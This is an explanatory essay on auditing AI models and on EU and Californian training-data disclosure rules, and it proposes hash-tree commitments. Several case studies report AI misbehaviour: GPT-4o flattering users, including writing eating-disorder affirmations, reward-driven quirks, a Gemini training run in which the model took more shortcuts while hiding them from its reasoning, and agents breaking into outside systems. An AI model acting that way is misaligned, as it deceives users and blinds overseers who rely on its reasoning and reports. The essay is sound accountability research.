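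Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's weights would help with some of this. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and see whether the answers shift, but one with the weights can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to treat them differently, even in untested conversations.

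"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This information lets auditors trace a problem to its source. For example, if auditors know that a model's answers were rated by an unrepresentative group of people, they can test the model for that group's biases.

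The best argument for querying a model is that it tests the system people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that queries work on a model of any design and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. In AuditBench, the best query-based tools also found more hidden behaviours than the tools that used the weights.

But query results are a reliable guide to everyday behaviour only if the model stays the same and doesn't behave differently under test. AuditBench also tested only whether a behaviour could be discovered, in models with narrow, deliberately planted faults that may be easier to find than natural ones. Its result is no evidence that queries can identify causes, and it doesn't count against access to data and documentation, which its investigator never had. For an auditor trying to explain a failure, the case for that access is the stronger part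 of Casper and colleagues' argument. Inspecting the weights of the Slovene chatbot's model would probably not reveal which reference book the raters had used, but the raters' written instructions might.

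## Failures whose causes developers later disclosed

The Slovene case is invented, so nobody can find out which of its five explanations is right. But for a few real failures, the developer has published a cause, which we can compare with what outsiders guessed and what they could have tested.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote some, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update.

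OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to both training and system prompts, which left the cause unclear. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second statement (Willison, 2025). That statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a new way of using ChatGPT's memory of its users, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

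An outsider who had saved answers from before the update could have put the same questions to the new version and shown that the flattery had increased. They could also have ruled out anything the two versions shared, such as the web pages in the original pretraining data, as the sole cause of the difference. But they could not have reliably told from prompting whether the cause was a reward based on user ratings or flattering example answers in post-training.

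None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, so they missed the problem. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Even an auditor with full access might not have found the cause by adding the changes to the old model one at a time, because each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A thorough test would train a version of the model for each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. OpenAI mentions no such test and calls its explanation an "early assessment".

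### Goblins in ChatGPT

Later OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. On 28 April 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, pointed to a line about goblins in OpenAI's system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that Mollick assumed the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right, but his guess did not explain what caused the habit.

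OpenAI published the origin a day later, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Relative to the number of responses, that makes goblins about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it:

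(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the models' answers as training examples. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

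An auditor with text-only access could have linked the goblins to the Nerdy personality by asking the same questions under each personality and counting mentions of goblins. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 could then have shown that the Nerdy prompt was not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often.

An auditor with the fine-tuning data could have found the goblin examples with a keyword search and concluded, partly correctly, that the dataset caused the habit. The examples probably did reinforce it. But if OpenAI is correct, a model wrote them after an earlier reward had trained it to mention goblins, and an auditor would need the reward scores to discover this.

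OpenAI's evidence is good for a developer's account, but it does not include a model trained without the Nerdy reward. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data in the same clean-up, so a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not by itself show how much each measure contributed.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

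Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

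| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have seen an improvement, whether they counted words or the shortcuts the model openly discussed. To notice the problem, they would have had to check the solutions, for example by running the model's code on cases that a shortcut would not handle.

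Google also did a second run in which whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because a model may learn to take more shortcuts during training even if its reasoning isn't penalised.

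Outsiders could not have seen this failure, which occurred in a small run that did not contribute to any model Google released. It still matters to auditors because a similar accident in a released model could make the model's reasoning look cleaner than its behaviour.

### Grok's offensive posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders had much more evidence than in the other cases because xAI published some of Grok's instructions. These outsiders offered at least three kinds of explanation.

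The first was Grok's instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had already blamed them for a rightward tilt that morning. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to a new line that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and thought training had probably played a part too.

In a CNN report carried by KION, the computing professor Mark Riedl argued that a model must have been trained on conspiracy theories to talk about them, and named the forum 4chan as a possible source. Experts also told CNN that rewards in training might have contributed. A commentary in Tech Policy Press blamed deliberate design choices and argued that this was clear without the training data.

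xAI then blamed the instructions, though not simply the ones that everybody could read. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a software update late on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones, as The Decoder reported. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

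Riedl and xAI could both be right, because Riedl was explaining how Grok was able to write such posts and xAI was explaining why it started to do so that night. Extremist text in the training data may have been necessary, but it was presumably there the week before as well. The outdated instructions may also have been necessary without being sufficient, because a model with different training might have refused to follow them. The timing therefore doesn't establish xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

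Outsiders could test this cause more directly than the other three. An auditor who can set a model's system prompt could supply the same posts with and without the outdated instructions and compare the replies. Running the same test on another company's model would show whether Grok was unusually compliant. The auditor would need the exact instructions and the version of Grok running at the time, and the result would still depend on how closely the test matched xAI's own software.

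*The New York Times* did something similar on a larger scale, putting the same political questions to Grok under successive instructions. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, according to The Decoder. On social topics such as abortion, Grok still leaned left. The instructions evidently changed many of Grok's answers, but they did not override everything the model had learned.

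In a smaller case from the same month, an outsider worked out the cause before xAI explained it. Users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering contentious questions, but not harmless ones such as which mango is best. Its published system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. The Decoder reported Willison's best guess, which was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what the company or Musk might have said (quoted in Willison, 2025).

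Ordinary probing worked for Willison because he could see the model's searches, which showed what it was doing, and its published prompt, which ruled out the most obvious cause. Neither would have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery. His explanation also covered only what the model inferred, not which part of its training had taught it to defer to its owner.

### Where the causes lay

| Failure | Cause, according to the developer | What would confirm it |
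|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Several changes together, including a reward from user ratings | Versions trained with different combinations of the changes |
| Goblins | A reward for playful style, then reuse of the models' own answers | A model trained without the reward |
| Unmentioned shortcuts | A penalty that also covered the reasoning | Two runs that differ only in what the penalty covers |
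| Grok's posts | Outdated instructions | The same model with and without the instructions |

Three of the four failures came mainly from rewards or penalties, and one from instructions. No developer blamed the pretraining data, although OpenAI did not say at which stage it added the "fresher data" to GPT-4o. A list of data sources, such as the EU's public summary, would not have revealed any of the four causes. Membership inference and extraction would not have helped either, since none of the failures came from a particular text.

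These four cases cannot show how often pretraining data cause failures. None was traced to pretraining data, but even if the cases were a random sample of all failures, that result would be compatible with a true share of up to about 53%, since the chance of finding none in four would still be about 5% (0.47⁴). The sample is also far from random, because developers chose to publish these cases. A failure that starts with an update is easier to explain than one that has been there from the beginning. If a model has always given poor medical advice in Slovene, for example, its developer has no better version to restore and no obvious date to investigate. Developers who face copyright claims also have a reason to say little about their pretraining data.

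Other evidence gives good reason not to assume that rewards are usually to blame for such failures. Researchers at Google DeepMind were surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining combined with fine-tuning on examples, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They presented this as an informal update, and part of it relied on automated ratings with many likely false positives, but they could compare the model at different stages.

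### Whether to believe the developers

The developers themselves supplied the causes listed in the table for all four failures. Blaming outdated code for a model's praise of Hitler is less embarrassing than saying the model itself tended to produce it, and outsiders have not seen the logs that would show which explanation is correct.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. An automated system discovered the mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

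OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI but described how the tests could have missed serious damage. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, 15 attempts in every million would be affected. The model might learn to stop mentioning this wish without any change in OpenAI's general measure.

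Whether so few attempts could matter depends on the total amount of training. OpenAI did not publish that figure because it is commercially sensitive, and the reviewer considered it the most important fact missing from the account. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's main questions before publication, but the reviewer still judged the account "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI reports only the evidence that suits it.

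## What disclosure laws require and what developers have published

The causes of those four failures became public because the developers chose to explain them. EU law requires less than that, but it requires it of every developer. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and include the ones behind chatbots. The duty applies even to developers who give their models away. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

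### The template, field by field

Developers have to fill in a form, the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training, and all training data, whether or not copyright protects them. For each kind of data, the developer ticks one of three size bands:

| | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
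|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens | Under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio and video (separately), in hours | Under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle size band for text is so wide that its largest dataset could be 10,000 times the size of its smallest. The top band has no upper limit and no longer separates large models from small ones. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared summaries from seven developers and found SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters, in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5.

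The developer also gives the latest date on which it collected data and describes the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official languages. It doesn't have to give each language's share. The longest part of the form is about sources:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
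| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period, the kinds of site and content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated them, if those are on the market, and a description of any others |
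| Anything else, including human ratings | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only collections of more than 300 billion tokens, so it could leave out the name of a Slovene collection of 5 billion.

An auditor could learn much more from the domain list. If a developer had crawled 20 million domains, it would have to name 2 million of them, and the larger Slovene pharmacy sites might well be among them. If they were, an auditor could be confident that the developer had trained on something from those sites, though not necessarily on a given leaflet. Small and medium-sized firms have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

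MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion about the scope of this requirement. The wording of the notice may have contributed, since it describes a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", while the form itself calls for a list of their names and suggests a downloadable file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes a list.

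In the last part of the form, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The form does not require the developer to describe how it filtered the data for quality, although a filter that works badly in Slovene could have thrown out the pages with the new dose.

### What developers may keep to themselves

Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data or the individual works in it. They also don't have to describe material that a model consults while answering, unless the model also learns from it, so the health service's dosing table would not appear in any summary.

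The European Commission bases these limits on the AI Act's recitals, which call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and that takes account of trade secrets. It seeks to protect sensitive information about data sources and the precise way developers select data and train their models. It therefore demands the most detail about public datasets, which anyone can inspect. It demands little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts themselves. That is a good reason for the rights holders, but it doesn't help an auditor, who has never seen the contracts.

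The Commission says the summaries should help people enforce their copyright and data protection rights, help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, and help researchers study its limitations and risks. The form is best suited to enforcing rights, since a publisher can look for its own domain in the list. The other purposes depend much more on proportions, which developers may keep secret. Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint for the template, wanted precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office "settled for broad, approximate ranges".

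The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a developer used specific content. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a domain outside the top 10%. A publisher who doubts the answer still needs a canary, a successful extraction or a court order to check it.

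### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. It follows the template's order, and most of its answers are short.

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Size | Top band for text, images, audio and video |
| Languages | "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages" |
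| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Crawling | By GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Categories such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers |

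Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, released in dated versions. If OpenAI had named the versions it used, an auditor could check whether they contain the old Slovene leaflet. If the leaflet were missing, the auditor could rule out that the model got it from Common Crawl. Its presence would not prove that OpenAI trained on it, because OpenAI filtered the data before training.

The list of large datasets may also be incomplete. OpenAI ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named no large ones. If no dataset exceeded 3% of the total for its type, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of each type, since 33 could make up at most 99%. It may have used that many, but an outsider can't tell.

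The form asks developers to name domains, and OpenAI's answer falls short of that. The crawling period is also odd because it goes back to March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, and the field is for pages that the developer crawled or had others crawl on its behalf. OpenAI doesn't explain the date.

OpenAI's answers on user data are also hard to interpret. It ticked "no" for data from interactions with the model and "yes" for data from its other services, then named ChatGPT and Codex as services whose conversations it "may use". The "no" could simply mean that the public hadn't used GPT-6 Astra before its release.

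The field on synthetic data is the most useful one for explaining behaviour. If GPT-6 Astra kept mentioning goblins, an auditor would learn from this field that it had trained on text from GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. That would make the text a plausible source of the habit but wouldn't show that it was the cause, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of the text it used or at which stage of training. OpenAI also doesn't name the third-party models, so an auditor can't use the summary to check most suspicions of distillation from another company's model.

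OpenAI states that its answers on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if their contents are identical, but wants the developer to name each version. If a later version of GPT-6 Astra started giving an outdated dose, an auditor could not tell from this summary whether the training data had changed.

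Suppose the Slovene chatbot ran on GPT-6 Astra. The crawling period given in the summary fits both old and recent pages about the drug. OpenAI used other models to generate data in languages where training data are scarce, which might include Slovene, so bad machine translation is still a possible explanation. OpenAI also had experienced professionals create examples of office work, but it doesn't mention who rated Slovene answers or which reference books they used. The dosing table and the missing filter are outside the summary's scope. An auditor who had read all seven pages still couldn't rule out any of the five explanations.

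### The summary for Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative published one summary for four versions of its open model Apertus. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, recommend it as an example for other developers. They found that every field was either answered or clearly marked as not applicable. Their main complaint was that some answers contained irrelevant information.

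Disclosure was easier for Apertus's developers than for OpenAI. According to Maynard, they ticked "no" for user data, commercially licensed data and data they had crawled themselves, so they could skip many of the fields that OpenAI answered vaguely. Most of what they had left to disclose was public datasets, which they had no commercial reason to hide.

For an auditor, the more important difference is that the Apertus training data are public. Anyone with enough storage can search the data for the leaflet, or count the Slovene medical pages and try to date them. The template doesn't require developers to publish the texts or the counts, so the developer of a closed model could fill in every field as thoroughly as the Apertus summary does, and an auditor still couldn't run these checks.

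### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla turned the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important questions carry more weight. The scores feed into a transparency grade, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

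In January 2026 they found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

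In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft was not yet obliged to publish a summary, because it had released Phi-4 in 2024.

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an auditor can learn from it. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, although it used only licensed data and the template requires very little information about such data. Fields that don't apply to a model don't count towards the grade, so developers that use few types of data source have fewer chances to lose points.

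Small differences between grades also mean little. One person scored each document and a second checked the result, so we can't tell how much two independent scorers would have differed. The overall scores are supposed to be averages of the scores for each part of the form, but the published numbers don't quite match. Bielik's published usefulness score is 71.1%, but its parts average 83.5%, which would probably have meant a B+ instead of a C+. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is far too large for these problems to explain.

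None of the early documents came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any by March. That changed around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that the Lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. Most got about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The Lab found no summary for another 20 models that it thought should have had one.

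The faults in OpenAI's summary were common. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving a version, and the Lab found no developer that named the websites it had crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawler, so website owners could not tell which one to block. Google covered whole families of models with one document, although it had trained the models differently. The Lab also had great trouble finding the documents. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with the model's other documentation.

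By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, its online tracker, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

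The Lab gave a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it had graded. The increase from 39 to 80 does not show that enforcement doubled compliance, because some of the models were new, and 12 of the 16 documents still awaiting a grade came from Microsoft, several of them for old models whose deadline is in 2027. The figure of 46 is the Lab's preliminary estimate. It includes, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

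Developers have offered little public defence of their summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January press report in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working out what the rules required, while Mistral did not reply. The researchers also invited the developers of the four early summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus team had responded by the time the paper was written. That team confirmed the faults and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

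### What the AI Office can demand in confidence

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public cannot see. Its contents, set out in Annex XI, include where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, the number of data points and their main characteristics, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The last item could matter a great deal, since rewards and penalties caused most of the failures that developers have explained.

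Under Article 91, the Commission may request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). If the answers are not enough, the AI Office may test the model itself. Article 92 permits such tests to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

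Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, this access may include the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and the right to inspect and alter the model's state during a conversation. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may also make the developer switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which addresses Casper and colleagues' worry about developers knowing the test prompts.

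The regulation's list of examples does not mention training data, but the list is open-ended and staff-level access might include the data. The permitted reasons are a bigger obstacle for the Slovene case. A wrong dose in one language is hardly a systemic risk, and it does not by itself show that the developer broke the Act. Even if the AI Office found the cause, outsiders might not be able to check its reasoning, because the experts it appoints must keep what they learn confidential and the Commission must not disclose business secrets from its proceedings.

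According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said these were developers who had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

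Other requests concerned safety. In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. This shows that the AI Office is willing to press developers for more than they offer, although these requests concerned security, not training data. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab still described the AI Office's investigation into the public summaries as under way, and no fine over a summary had become public.

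### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range, so Californian summaries need not be more precise about the data mixture than European ones. The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic described sources mostly by category.

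Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that neither law will make developers accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden. The goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward, are an example.

xAI objects that AB 2013 already goes too far. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets without compensation and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

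## What disclosure would have to contain to make explanations checkable

A disclosure is checkable if some test could show it to be false. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's training data have "substantial representation across EU official languages" is not checkable, because no token count could contradict it. A statement that 0.2% of the tokens are Slovene would be checkable if someone outside OpenAI could count them.

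Someone also has to check that disclosures are accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares laws on training data with American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the agency and the Department of Agriculture both stopped checking labels by random sampling.

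For each aim of transparency law, Shen and colleagues list the minimum a developer would have to disclose and how anyone could verify it. The table does the same for claims about presence, composition and cause. It also covers a claim the others depend on, that the developer actually trained the model on the disclosed data.

| Claim | Disclosure it needs | Test that could refute it | Who needs access |
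|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: the old leaflet was in the data | Dataset versions, all domains, a lookup service and a commitment | Look up the leaflet; check extracted texts against the commitment | Anyone, through the lookup service |
| Composition: most Slovene medical pages predate 2022 | Counts by language, topic and year of writing | Read a random sample | An auditor bound to confidentiality |
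| Cause: the old pages produced the old dose | Training stages, rewards, rater instructions and saved versions of the model | Question each version; repeat a stage without the suspect material | An auditor who chooses the tests and a developer who runs them |
| The disclosed data trained this model | A full record of the training run | Repeat parts of the run | An auditor with the data, the weights and suitable hardware |

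### Presence: names, domains and a lookup service

The easiest improvement is for developers to name their datasets exactly, for example by listing the monthly versions of Common Crawl they used. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the EU template also include the summary's version, with links to earlier versions and to the summary of any base model. They also suggest a central website for all summaries. An auditor could then tell whether a summary covers the version of the model that gave the old dose, but these changes would not make vague answers in the summary more specific.

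Developers could also list every domain they crawled. The current template covers at most the top 10%, which probably leaves out the website of a small Slovene clinic. Length is no obstacle, since 20 million domain names of 20 characters each would fit in a 400-megabyte file.

A domain list doesn't show which pages the developer kept. To disclose that, the developer could run a lookup service where anyone can ask whether a given text is in the training data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one. They also point out that nobody can verify the answers without access to the data, so a developer could falsely answer no to any publisher that might sue.

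### Committing to a dataset

A commitment makes such a lie risky. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the whole dataset, which reveals none of the texts but makes any later change to them detectable. The developer computes this fingerprint with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a fixed-length number called its hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

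For a dataset of four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer builds a hash tree as follows:

1. Compute the hash of each document.
2. Join the hashes of A and B and hash the result. Do the same for C and D.
3. Join these two new hashes and hash the result. This last hash, the root, is the commitment.

To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer sends the auditor C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the other two hashes in the right order and checks that the final hash equals the published root. A document that was not in the dataset would fail this check.

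A dataset of *n* documents requires log₂ *n* extra hashes, rounded up, so doubling the dataset adds one. Ten billion documents require 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training texts, uses a hash tree of this kind. It adds a random number before hashing so that someone who guesses a text can't confirm the guess by hashing it.

A developer can use a plain hash tree to prove that a text is present in the training data, but not that it is absent. To prove absence, the developer can sort the documents by hash and show the two neighbouring entries between which the text's hash would fall. This works only if somebody has checked the sorting.

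The developer has to publish the root of the hash tree before training, or at least before anyone complains. Otherwise it can remove the leaflet from the record before computing the root. A single processor core can hash ten trillion tokens, very roughly 40 terabytes of text, in about a day, so the computation required is hardly a reason not to do it. However, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that the tree protects the record without proving that the training was done as described.

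### Near-copies and omissions

A lookup by hash finds only exact copies. Suppose the Slovene health ministry looks up its leaflet, which the developer's crawler saved with a menu and a cookie notice. The saved page has a different hash from the ministry's file, so the lookup would correctly return no match, even though the model trained on every sentence of the leaflet.

Hashing short, overlapping passages helps auditors match lightly edited copies. A 500-word leaflet contains 488 sequences of 13 words. Changing one word in the middle breaks 13 of these sequences, and the other 475 still match. The hash tree would have trillions of entries instead of billions, but each proof would need only about ten more hashes. Changing every thirteenth word would break all 488 sequences, as would a paraphrase or a translation. To find rewritten text, an auditor would need to search the data by meaning,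 which requires access to the texts themselves.

Extraction is more useful to outsiders once the developer has committed to a dataset. If an auditor extracts a long, distinctive passage and the developer can't find it in the committed data, the developer has probably left something out of the commitment. A canary that ranks first among 1,000 candidates but is missing from the data would be similar evidence. The auditor should search for near-copies before accusing the developer, because Shen and colleagues cite work in which models produced passages verbatim that did not appear in their training data.

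This check can show that a commitment is false, but passing it doesn't prove that the commitment is true. Most training text can't be extracted from the model, so a developer who omitted a few thousand old Slovene pages would be unlikely to get caught.

### Composition: letting an auditor draw a sample

An auditor can check a claim about what share of a dataset's documents are of a given kind by reading a small random sample. A sample of 10,000 documents gives the share with a 95% margin of error of at most 0.98 percentage points, whether the dataset holds ten million documents or ten billion. At a minute per document, one person could read the sample in about a month of full-time work.

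The developer must publish the root before the auditor draws random positions in the tree, and then hand over the documents at those positions with their proofs. The auditor chooses the positions because a developer could pick flattering documents. The auditor should also sample from the sequence in which the model received its training text, because developers repeat some sources and not others, and a page that appears ten times should count ten times.

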